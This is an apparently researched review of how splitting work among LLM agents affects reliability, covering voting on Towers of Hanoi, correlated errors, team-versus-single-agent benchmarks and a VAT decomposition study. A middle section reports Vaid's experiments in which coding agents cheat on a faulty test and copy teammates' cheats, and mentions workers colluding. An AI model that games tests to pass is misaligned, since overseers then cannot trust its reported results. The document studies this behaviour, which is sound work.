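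Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt made no real difference. Removing randomness from the sampling did not help either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles with ordinary sampling and none without randomness. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a basic difficulty carrying out exact procedures.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains the failures differently, arguing that each move in this puzzle is a trivial decision, so a long solution is not a difficult one. Models that had to write a program instead of a list of moves solved 15 disks with very high accuracy. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a variant that shuffles the disks' labels so that a model cannot recite a memorised solution. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell as it would if small random errors were accumulating, and voting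 removes errors of that kind.

The strategy in MAKER's prompts can't explain its success, since giving one to the undivided models did not help them. But MAKER also used a different model, gave each worker a fresh prompt and added votes, so comparing it with the Apple results doesn't show which of these changes mattered. As a rough estimate from the chain rule, single moves without voting at p = 0.998 would solve eight disks 60% of the time, ten disks 13% of the time and 20 disks essentially never. Division may therefore have helped somewhat by itself, but the million-step result depends on the voting.

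Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, ran a controlled comparison, with the same models and strategy in every condition. Giving each worker one move generally worked better than asking for a single long reply, or having the model write as many moves as it could and then restart from where it had stopped. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better with restarts on the larger versions of a second puzzle.

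### What the puzzle made easy

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so no model had to work out the subtasks. The steps are sufficient by definition, because correct moves in the right order solve the puzzle. Every step is of the same kind, so one error rate describes them all. A worker needs to know only the current position and the previous move. Votes can be counted by checking whether answers are identical, whereas two good paragraphs or two good programs rarely match word for word. Ordinary code can also solve the whole puzzle in an instant.

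Meyerson and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They respond to the last one by saying that they wanted to test whether model-based systems can scale to very many steps, not to find the solution. They answer the complaint that real tasks tolerate a few errors by arguing that some safety-critical systems do not, and that a zero-error target exposes problems a looser one would hide. They deliberately supplied the strategy, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. When wording differs, they suggest using a model to judge whether the answers mean the same thing. They accept that finding a good decomposition is an open problem, and report a small experiment on multiplication in which models also propose and vote on the decomposition.

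These replies are fair if the claim is that voting can keep a long, uniform procedure free of errors. Meyerson and colleagues also hope that such systems could solve problems "at the level of organizations and societies". The supplied parts matter more for that goal than the million steps do. For instance, replacing exact matching with a model's judgement would bring back a fallible verifier at every step, and the formula has no term for the verifier's mistakes.

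### A puzzle with hard steps

The uniformity of the steps matters a great deal. The method had completed a million moves of Towers of Hanoi, but it did much worse when Pushkin and Abbé tried it on Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue pieces have to swap places along a single row with one empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Again they supplied the strategy, gave each worker one move and required a lead of three votes. The model o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11 (143 moves) but only 16% with n = 12 (168 moves).

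Voting usually fails on a step where the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, and average error rates can hide such steps. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step. On Checkers Jumping, it was almost never wrong on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and a single wrong answer gets the rest, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% of the time with k = 10. One such step is enough to ruin the solution, because later workers see only the faulty position and can't repair it.

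The difficulty was mostly in writing out the new position rather than in choosing a move. The model tended to drop a piece from a long row of identical pieces, which left the row one cell too short, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

Pushkin and Abbé present this as a limit of the MAKER approach, and doubt that discarding suspicious replies would help much when a model repeats an error confidently. But their test used voting without discarding, and code can easily reject a row of the wrong length. MAKER's format rules for the Towers of Hanoi include an equivalent check, that all 20 disks are present. A similar check here would have removed many of the repeated errors before the vote. A simple check based on knowledge of the task can therefore help more than any number of extra votes.

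Their own remedy, LEAD, gives workers slightly larger pieces. If the votes on a step are not unanimous, workers predict the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. The system then uses these overlapping predictions to vote on the disputed step. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13, using more than four times as many tokens as plain voting. Slightly larger subtasks can be more reliable than the smallest possible ones because some steps are hard only as starting points. On its hardest step, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two moves earlier.

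### When voters share a mistake

A hard step is one case of correlated errors, which also arise when workers rely on the same faulty document or have learned the same misconception. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, give a simple model of the effect. Nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. Normally each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the majority is then wrong in 1.96% of cases. Now let a shared failure occur in 10% of cases, and let each worker be wrong 80% of the time when it does. The majority is wrong in 98.04% of those cases, so its overall error rate is

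0.9 × 1.96% + 0.1 × 98.04% = 11.57%.

More voters would reduce this only to 10%, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right on ordinary cases but also more likely to be wrong on cases where the voters share a failure.

Even very rare voting errors can make a long chain of steps fail. For a 99% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, the majority vote must be wrong on fewer than about one step in 100 million.

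Shared failures also make agreement less reassuring. If each worker is wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, then 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. In this version of the model, the best policy for an orchestrator that can verify only some results is to check unanimous votes first, which lowers the error rate to 6.73%. Checking cases at random leaves it at 9.41%, and checking the close votes, which would be the natural choice, leaves it at 9.98%.

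*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), from the company Lyzr, describes a system built on the opposite assumption. The system divides a task into atomic actions, has five model calls carry out each one, groups answers with similar meanings and takes the largest group. If the vote is too close, it adds calls, up to 13. The name comes from a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. Patel and colleagues say their system meets this standard in financial processing, customer support and contract analysis, even though each call is wrong 5% of the time.

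The paper's appendix says that the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so they were calculated by assuming independent errors, and nobody counted defects. The calculation is also wrong, because the formula gives about 1 defect per million for 13 workers, and 3.4 is the standard's own figure. The formula also doesn't describe the system, which usually stops at five votes. By the same formula, at least four of five workers are wrong 30 times in a million, and if their wrong answers agree, they form a clear majority and the system collects no more votes.

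Patel and colleagues do consider correlation, and their own bound undermines the headline. If the correlation between workers' errors is ρ, they show that the error rate of the vote is at most

(1 − ρ) × (the error rate with independent workers) + ρ × (the error rate of one worker).

They put ρ, the correlation between workers' errors, at about 0.08 for models from different companies. With 5% error per worker, the bound is about 4,000 defects per million, over a thousand times the target. They nevertheless state that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. That figure comes from an algebra mistake that gives one minus the correct limit, which is about 0.00005 for 13 workers. They acknowledge elsewhere that voting cannot correct an error that all the workers share.

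*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how correlated models' errors are, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of question with known answers: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, whether a program works, and whether a statement is true or a common misconception. It estimated latent correlation, which treats each vote as the result of an underlying score and measures how closely two voters' scores move together. The median correlation between repeated samples from one model was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, and taking the majority of three samples gained almost nothing. The correlation between openly available models from different families was still about 0.6.

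Li and Hai also give the error rate that remains with infinitely many voters. If each is right with probability p and the latent correlation is ρ, it is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ = 0.6, workers who are wrong 20% of the time still produce a majority that is wrong 14% of the time. For workers with the 5% error rate that Patel and colleagues assume, the floor is about 1.7%, or 17,000 defects per million. (Latent correlations run higher than the plain correlations in the Six Sigma paper, so 0.6 and 0.08 are not on the same scale, but the resulting error rates can be compared.)

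These measurements seem to contradict MAKER, which resampled a single model and got every step right. The difference is probably in the kind of error. In the Towers of Hanoi, workers occasionally slip on steps they can do correctly, and the next worker probably won't slip in the same place. In Li and Hai's tasks, a model that misjudges a claim tends to misjudge it every time. Voting therefore corrects slips well but does little for misjudgements. An orchestrator can tell which kind of error it has by repeating the step and checking whether the wrong answers recur.

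The same pattern appears when models review work instead of voting on it. *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound under which errors shrink exponentially as independent reviewers are added. On a set of short programming problems, going from one reviewer to three raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

### Workers who see each other's work

MAKER's workers at least vote without seeing each other's answers, which Meyerson and colleagues suggest also makes it harder for them to collude. Many other agent teams share a file, chat or code repository where every worker can read what the others have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how such a shared record affects a team, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

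Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass all the tests. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for exactly that input. Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

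Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, where code that passed the tests was automatically labelled "accepted". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A false acceptance therefore let one bad result through and also changed how other agents did their own tasks, and a vote among those agents would have confirmed the cheat. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every cheating agent had written its own code, so a search for duplicates would not have revealed the common source.

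Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record noted that an audit had overturned the approval and that the cheater had been penalised. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Checking each result before the next worker uses it therefore isn't enough if later workers can still see the rejected work. Deleting it seems the obvious precaution, though Vaid did not test that.

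Describing a weak check to agents can lead them to exploit it, even when they have no teammates. When lone agents read one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, with one planted agent that cheated in every round. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, both for an agent and for its neighbours. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

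The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may not carry over to other settings. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats from teammates' code. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so the figures don't measure how often such a cascade would start in ordinary work.

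The timing of a warning and the separation between agents both affected how often agents cheated. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the record already marked the cheat as accepted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%.

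## Controlled comparisons of divided and undivided work

In June 2025, two AI companies published opposite advice about dividing work among agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that multi-agent systems are fragile. The next day, Anthropic described a research tool in which an orchestrator assigns searches to subagents that report back to it, and wrote that the tool outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test.

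Cognition's objection concerns decisions that agents make without announcing them. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, lists the two principles behind it: agents should share their full histories, and "actions carry implicit decisions" that do damage when they conflict. In Cognition's example, different agents make the background, the bird and the pipes for the video game Flappy Bird. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, points out that these pieces must match in style and scale, and that they can clash even if every agent has read the whole task.

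Agents that write code in parallel run into the same problem. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Cognition's Walden Yan, describes subagents that choose conflicting programming interfaces or duplicate each other's code. Giving every subagent the main agent's full history helps, but agents working at the same time still cannot see each other's decisions as they make them. This is a failure of sufficiency, because the combined program can still be wrong when each piece meets its own description.

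Anthropic's evidence comes from work with few such decisions. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's example of naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator divided this into separate look-ups, none of which depended on another's result, and found the answers. A single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

The 90.2% gain doesn't measure the effect of division alone, because the divided system also did more computation. According to figures Willison quotes, single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The divided system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent would. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that token use explained about 80% of the performance differences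 in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's own post, excerpted in *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, likewise says that dividing the work succeeds mainly because it lets the system use enough tokens on the problem.

A single agent with four times the budget might have done as well, since it could have searched for longer or compared several attempts. But the Claude models that Anthropic used could hold only 200,000 tokens in context, and each subagent had its own context. Once one context is full, dividing the task may be the only practical way to spend more tokens on it. In that case, it is hard, even in principle, to separate the effect of division from that of extra computation. For tasks that fit comfortably in one context, giving the single agent and the divided system the same budget is a fair test.

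### Five ways to organise the same models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a large test of this kind. The researchers, from Google and MIT, kept prompts and tools the same and set out to match the computation as well. The version of April 2026 covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements and six benchmarks. (The full grid would have 270, but Anthropic had withdrawn one model before the last two benchmarks were added.)

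The first arrangement is a single agent. The other four are teams:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the task among three workers, reads their results, and can send them out again for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also message each other.

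Only the centralised and hybrid teams have an orchestrator that decomposes the task. The independent team's work is closer to three attempts at the same task than to a division of it, which matters when interpreting some of the paper's best-known numbers.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate, followed by the relative change for two kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
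|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

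With the benchmarks weighted equally, single agents succeeded 45.5% of the time and centralised teams 44.0%. These averages are close even though centralised teams had a very large gain on one benchmark and a very large loss on another. Debating teams did best on web browsing (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%), and every kind of team did much worse than single agents on PlanCraft.

Kim and colleagues looked at the agents' logs to see why. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The orchestrator instead had one worker research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two workers were redundant, since the look-up is instant and every worker can see the inventory. For a question about a company merger, by contrast, one worker read regulatory news, another read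 official filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent working through such sources one after another covered them less thoroughly.

The PlanCraft result shows that a bad split does harm, but not that every split of that task would. An orchestrator could have noticed that three short moves were not worth dividing and given the whole job to one worker, as the planner in Maestro Order is designed to do. The study did not score the orchestrators' decompositions, so its results can't separate the harm of dividing the task from the harm of dividing it badly.

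### Was the computation really equal?

The paper describes the systems as matched, with a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but its other figures are hard to reconcile with that. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The settings in the appendix allowed a single agent 10 iterations and a centralised team 45 (three workers with three iterations each in each of five rounds). Centralised teams also had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, at almost the same success rate, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

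A smaller total amount of computation can't explain the teams' losses on PlanCraft, although each worker had only a share of the team's total. The gain on financial analysis may come partly from extra computation, as Anthropic's did. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the same extra computation didn't help centralised teams on web browsing or office tasks.

### What the 17.2 measures

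Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams, whose orchestrator checks the workers' results before combining them. The factors for hybrid and debating teams are 5.1 and 7.8. The figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes, since an agent that fails half its tasks can't fail 17 times as often.

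The paper derives the number from an analysis of tokens in the logs and defines it as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The ratio of failed tasks is far smaller, about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the paper's average success rates, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams failed 53.7%, almost the same as single agents.

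The independent design also fits poorly with the usual explanation that one worker's mistake cascades through the team, because workers in that design never see each other's results. A mistake can still reach the final answer, since nothing compares the outputs before joining them. In the researchers' statistical model, the error-amplification figure had no detectable direct effect on success (p = 0.658).

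Teams with central checking did make fewer mistakes of some kinds. The rate of failing to use information already established was 15.8–25.2% for single agents and 8.3% for centralised teams. This is some evidence against Cognition's worry, since the orchestrator seems to have preserved context that a lone agent lost. Numerical errors, including unit-conversion mistakes, fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. Coordination failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where messages could travel by more routes.

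### The 45% threshold

The paper's most practical claim is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a capable agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while coordination still adds overhead.

The figure comes from a regression, a statistical model fitted to all 260 configurations. Two of its terms determine the threshold. Writing P for the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale, the predicted benefit of adding agents is proportional to

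0.040 − 0.236 · P.

This reaches zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain (95% interval −0.074 to 0.155), so the true crossing point could be much lower or higher. The 0.236 is also uncertain. It is statistically significant if the 260 configurations are treated as independent observations (p = 0.004), but not if the calculation allows for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). There are only six benchmarks, and they differ in much more than difficulty.

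Kim and colleagues nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding, because one term stays significant after that correction. That term is the single agent's success rate by itself. Its positive coefficient means that systems of all kinds do better on tasks that single agents do well on, which is unsurprising and a different claim from saturation.

The averages in the table partly support the rule. On the three benchmarks where single agents scored above 45%, centralised teams did no better than single agents. On the three where single agents scored below 45%, teams did much better on one, about the same on another and worse on the third. For individual models, the rule matched 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks added last, but each of those benchmarks used only 20 tasks, so each success rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. A high single-agent score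 therefore seems a fair reason to doubt that a team will help, while a low score is only a weak reason to expect that it will.

The full model predicts about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held out of the fit. A much simpler version, using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, predicts 36%, so the measurements of overhead, messages, redundancy and error amplification add very little to this prediction. The full model does better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations.

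That success did not carry over when the researchers tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on the web-browsing benchmark. The formula selected the hybrid team for all three, but that team was best for none of them. With GPT-5.2, the best team scored 48%, against 45% for the model alone. The scores were 50% and 36% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 48% and 34% with Gemini 3 Flash. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the scores somewhat inflates the teams' advantage. Newer models don't all benefit more from working in teams. The relative gain was about 40% with the two Gemini models but only 7% with GPT-5.2, compared with 9% for the older models' best kind of team on the same benchmark.

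### One tax decision, grouped four ways

Santos's August 2026 study, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, comes closer than any of the comparisons above to isolating the effect of granularity. Santos changed only which worker did which subtask, whereas Kim and colleagues changed the whole organisation of a system at once.

The task was to work out the value-added tax on a sale within or between European countries. It had five subtasks: classify each item sold, determine which country's rules apply, look up the tax rate, check for exemptions, and decide who owes the tax. The last subtask is needed because in many sales between businesses in different countries, the customer reports the tax instead of the supplier (the "reverse charge"). A rule-based program generated 40 cases and the correct answer to every subtask.

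The four groupings used the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025), tools, output formats and checks. Ordinary code acted as the orchestrator, handing out subtasks in a fixed order and allowing a limited number of retries after a failed check. In the first grouping, one worker did all five subtasks. In the two-worker version, the first worker classified the items and chose the country, and the second did the rest. The three-worker version separated classification from the choice of country. The five-worker version had one worker for each subtask.

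Santos also tested a single agent that worked without the orchestrator. It wrote the complete answer and could redo the whole answer if it failed the checks. Santos ran each condition five times on every case. The last column comes from a separate test, described below, in which one subtask's record was false.

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Median time | Accuracy with a false record |
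|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 0.755 | 11,899 | 11.8 s | 0.560 |
| One wide worker | 0.720 | 11,317 | 12.1 s | 0.405 |
| Two workers | 0.830 | 14,590 | 15.8 s | 0.345 |
| Three workers | 0.830 | 13,591 | 16.7 s | 0.345 |
| Five workers | 0.770 | 15,845 | 18.4 s | 0.310 |

The intermediate groupings did best, as expected if wide workers get distracted and narrow ones lack context. But before seeing the results, Santos had set a standard of proof that at least one intermediate grouping had to beat both the widest and the finest version, with a 95% interval that excluded zero and an effect above a set minimum size. Two workers beat one by 11 points, with an interval from 1 to 21. They beat five workers by 6 points, but the interval, from −0.5 to 12.5, narrowly included zero. The three-worker version also failed to meet the standard. Santos therefore reports the hypothesis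 as unsupported and estimates that a proper test would need about 90 cases.

Where each wrong answer first went wrong is perhaps more useful to know than the averages. Dividing the work made it easier to choose the right country but harder to decide who owes the tax. With one wide worker, 23 of the 56 wrong answers began with the wrong country and the other 33 with the final decision about the tax. With two workers, no error began with the choice of country. With five, 39 of the 46 wrong answers began with the final decision, where a worker had to reconcile four records it had not written.

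Dividing the work also suited some cases better than others. On sales within one country, the wide worker was right 96% of the time and every division did worse. On sales between businesses in different countries, the wide worker was right 70% of the time, compared with 92% for three workers and 62% for five. These figures are rough because there were only ten cases of each kind, but they suggest that no single number of workers was best even within this small task.

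The two- and three-worker versions used the same worker for the last three subtasks and had identical accuracy, so splitting classification from the choice of country made no difference. Santos concludes that where the work is divided matters more than the number of workers, and suggests a single division between preparing the facts and deciding the tax. The study tested only four groupings, with one fixed order of merging, so this conclusion is only a reasonable guess about this task.

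### More tokens for the undivided agent

To test whether the two-worker version was more accurate only because it used more tokens, Santos gave the single agent a longer role description, worked examples and an instruction to use a scratchpad. The single agent then used 13,230 tokens per case, within 10% of the two-worker version. Its accuracy rose by one point to 0.765, still 6.5 points below the two-worker version. The interval for that difference runs from 16.5 points below to 2.5 points above. Under the rule set in advance, Santos must therefore report that extra tokens could explain the advantage.

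The extra tokens barely helped the single agent, though, which suggests the opposite. But a longer prompt is only one way to use extra tokens, and the experiment did not let the single agent make several attempts and choose among them by vote.

Another part of the study suggests that extra attempts might have helped more. Santos tested recovery by forcing a timeout on one worker in each case, and most versions returned to about their normal accuracy. The wide worker, which had to restart the whole case, rose from 0.720 to 0.880 while using about 2.9 times its usual number of tokens. Santos interprets this as selection, in which the worker produced several complete drafts and the checks removed some bad ones. That explanation is uncertain, since the single agent without an orchestrator also redid its whole answer and gained nothing. Still, the highest accuracy in the study came from an undivided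 worker with more computation.

### Checks that passed the wrong answers

The checks in this study covered the format of each record, its required fields, its citation of a tax rule, and whether the decision fitted the cited rule. Of the 1,000 runs in the main experiment, 219 gave a wrong answer, and 213 of those passed every check. (The count leaves out errors that the checks caught and the workers then repaired.)

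Those false acceptances probably explain why checking the parts separately brought no visible benefit. The wide worker's results were checked and repaired one subtask at a time, whereas the single agent had to redo its whole answer after a failure. The single agent was 3.5 points more accurate, a difference well within the margin of error. According to the formula for checking each step, gains are large only if the verifier catches most wrong results, and these checks evidently did not.

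To test this weakness directly, Santos then replaced one subtask's record in every case with a false one that had the right format and cited a plausible but wrong rule. Accuracy fell in all four conditions. The most finely divided version had the lowest final accuracy, at 0.310, but the two- and three-worker versions fell the most, by 48.5 points each. The wide worker fell by 31.5 points. The intervals around these falls overlap considerably, so their order is less certain than the overall decline.

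The orchestrated versions replaced the false record in about 78% of cases but still got most of the answers wrong. Sometimes the replacement was also wrong, and sometimes later workers had already used the false record. Workers had been told to rely on records that passed the checks, so a clear interface between them passed on the error as easily as it would have passed on a correct result.

The single agent without an orchestrator lost only 19.5 points, but comparing it with the orchestrated versions isn't fair. The harness overwrote the agent's record after the agent had finished the whole answer, so the false record could not influence its other decisions. The comparison among the four orchestrated versions doesn't have this problem.

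In the first version of the experiment, the worker that decided who owed the tax was mistakenly not given the list of items and prices, although it had to calculate an amount from them. The prices reached it only if an earlier worker copied them into its record. The two-worker version consistently failed on cases that needed an amount, until Santos found the omission, corrected the inputs and ran the main experiment again. Without the correction, the results would have shown a large penalty for dividing the task in two, caused by one missing input at a handover.

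### One writer and a separate reviewer

Cognition changed its position in April 2026, announcing that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several multi-agent designs (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises the company's account, in which only one agent should write at a time while others advise or criticise. This keeps the implicit decisions with the writing agent and still allows a separate check.

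In the main design, one agent writes code and a second reviews it without seeing the first agent's history. The reviewer sees the changes, reads whatever code it needs, and infers what the changes are supposed to do. Cognition gives two reasons for withholding the history. A model makes worse decisions when its context is long, and the writer's context is very long after hours of work. A reviewer that hasn't read the instructions may also question mistakes in them, such as a request for an insecure design.

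The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, and Cognition classes about 58% of them as severe. These figures come from use, not an experiment, and ZenML gives no false-alarm rate, no count of missed bugs, and no comparison with a reviewer that had read the full history or with the writer rereading its own code. The bugs found do show that two runs of similar models don't always miss the same things, at least when one starts afresh. That is more encouraging than the near-perfect correlations Li and Hai measured between repeated samples of one model, though their voters all judged the same question from the same evidence.

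The writer then has to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Only the writer has the user's instructions, so some of the "bugs" the reviewer reports will be the user's deliberate choices. Without this filter, the two agents could get stuck in a loop or start doing work that nobody requested. Cognition's first principle in 2025 was to share as much context as possible. This setup withholds context from the reviewer, which works only because the writer has all of it.

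Cognition also tried letting a small, fast model do the work and consult a stronger one when it got stuck. The first version disappointed, because the small model was bad at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. The results improved with a better small model, and pairs of strong models from different companies did well on difficult cases. Kim and colleagues have a few figures on the same question. On web browsing, they paired a strong and a weak model from one company and tried both assignments:

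| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

In all three pairs, the team did slightly better when the stronger model was used for the workers. The gaps are only two to five points, so they may be noise. Elsewhere, the paper gives a lower baseline for Claude, which would turn its small loss into a large gain. For GPT-5 and Gemini, using a weaker model in either role lowered the score far more than changing which role got the stronger model. The pieces were apparently not easy enough to make up for weaker workers, which is a warning for anyone who divides a task in order to give the pieces to weaker models.

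For longer projects, such as a week's work across many sets of changes, Cognition now uses a manager agent that splits the work among child agents and combines their results. This is much closer to the arrangement it warned against in 2025. The company says it is still working on making such a system feel as coherent as one agent. One open problem is how a child agent can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing. Cognition rejects free-form networks of agents that negotiate with each other.

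### Which tasks gain from division

Floyd attributes the 2025 dispute to differences in the work being divided. Anthropic divided look-ups that don't affect one another, while Cognition was dividing code in which every part constrains the rest. The controlled results mostly fit this explanation. Dividing the work helped most with financial questions that separate into news, filings and operations, and hurt most with crafting, where each move depends on the state left by the last one.

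General difficulty is a much worse predictor of the results. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and financial analysis (0.407) and crafting (0.419) scored almost the same despite their opposite results. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how badly teams did on the benchmark.

The number of tools is also a poor guide. The paper concludes that coordination hurts tasks with many tools most, but centralised teams lost only 1.2% on its office benchmark, which has 16 tools. They lost 19.2% on the command-line benchmark, which has two, and the researchers attribute that loss to the small number of tools. The tool effect is no longer statistically significant after the correction for related configurations.

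Division can also help when steps depend on each other. The five tax subtasks largely form a chain, yet the two- and three-worker versions had the highest accuracy in the main experiment. They did so even though the single agent was already right 75.5% of the time, far above the 45% at which extra agents are supposed to stop helping. It may matter more whether each worker receives everything its decision depends on. A chain can meet that condition if the records passed along it are complete. In the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, the current position and the previous move were enough.

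The evidence on software work is less clear. Centralised teams did only 3.1% worse on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller loss than Cognition's original argument would suggest. But the test covered only 20 tasks, each a single reported bug. Agents building a new product have to settle many questions of style and structure, so there are far more chances for their implicit decisions to conflict.

None of these experiments varied the quality of the verifier while keeping the division fixed, so they provide little evidence of how much good checks would add. They also report average success rather than reliability over repeated runs. In the tax study, an accuracy of 0.830 could mean that the system always got about 33 of the 40 cases right and always failed the other seven. A firm could then learn which cases to send to an accountant. The same accuracy could also mean that every case had an 83% chance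 of success on each run, and the chance of getting a given case right five times in a row would then be only 39%.

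## What the logs of running agent systems show

The controlled comparisons used tasks that researchers had picked, sometimes only 20 or 40. Logs of agents at work cover far more tasks, which people set because they wanted them done. But nobody assigns these tasks at random to one agent or to several. If agents tend to bring in other agents for hard tasks, divided tasks may fail more often even if dividing them helps. Working logs also rarely contain the right answer, so researchers can count an agent's actions but often can't tell whether it succeeded. Recorded benchmark runs include the right answers, but their tasks are artificial.

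### How many findings reach the top

Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, uses logs to estimate how much of what workers discover gets through to the agent that writes the final answer. The underlying model is a tree. A task needs N findings, such as the contents of a file or the result of a test, and the workers at the bottom discover them. Each agent that receives b items writes one summary and passes it up. Any single item survives the summary with probability

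r(b) = C · b^(−δ),

where C is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one, and δ describes how quickly that chance falls as more items compete for attention.

An agent working alone takes in all N findings and keeps N · r(N) = C · N^(1−δ) of them on average. In a tree with k levels of summary, each agent receives b = N^(1/k) items, and a finding has to survive k summaries. Since bᵏ = N, its chance of doing so is Cᵏ · N^(−δ), and the expected number of findings that reach the top is

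Cᵏ · N^(1−δ).

The number of levels appears only in Cᵏ. Adding levels makes contexts smaller, which reduces the crowding at each summary, but every finding then goes through more summaries, and the two effects cancel exactly. This leaves a factor of C for each level, and C can't exceed 1 because a summary can't turn one finding into two. In this model, an added level can therefore only lose findings, which contradicts the common argument that subagents preserve information by keeping contexts small.

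The cancellation depends on the formula for r(b). If an agent could summarise up to eight items with no loss but lost many when given more, two levels of agents summarising eight items each would preserve all 64 findings, while a single agent summarising all 64 would drop some. Rong He accepts this exception and recommends giving each agent as many items as it can summarise almost without loss.

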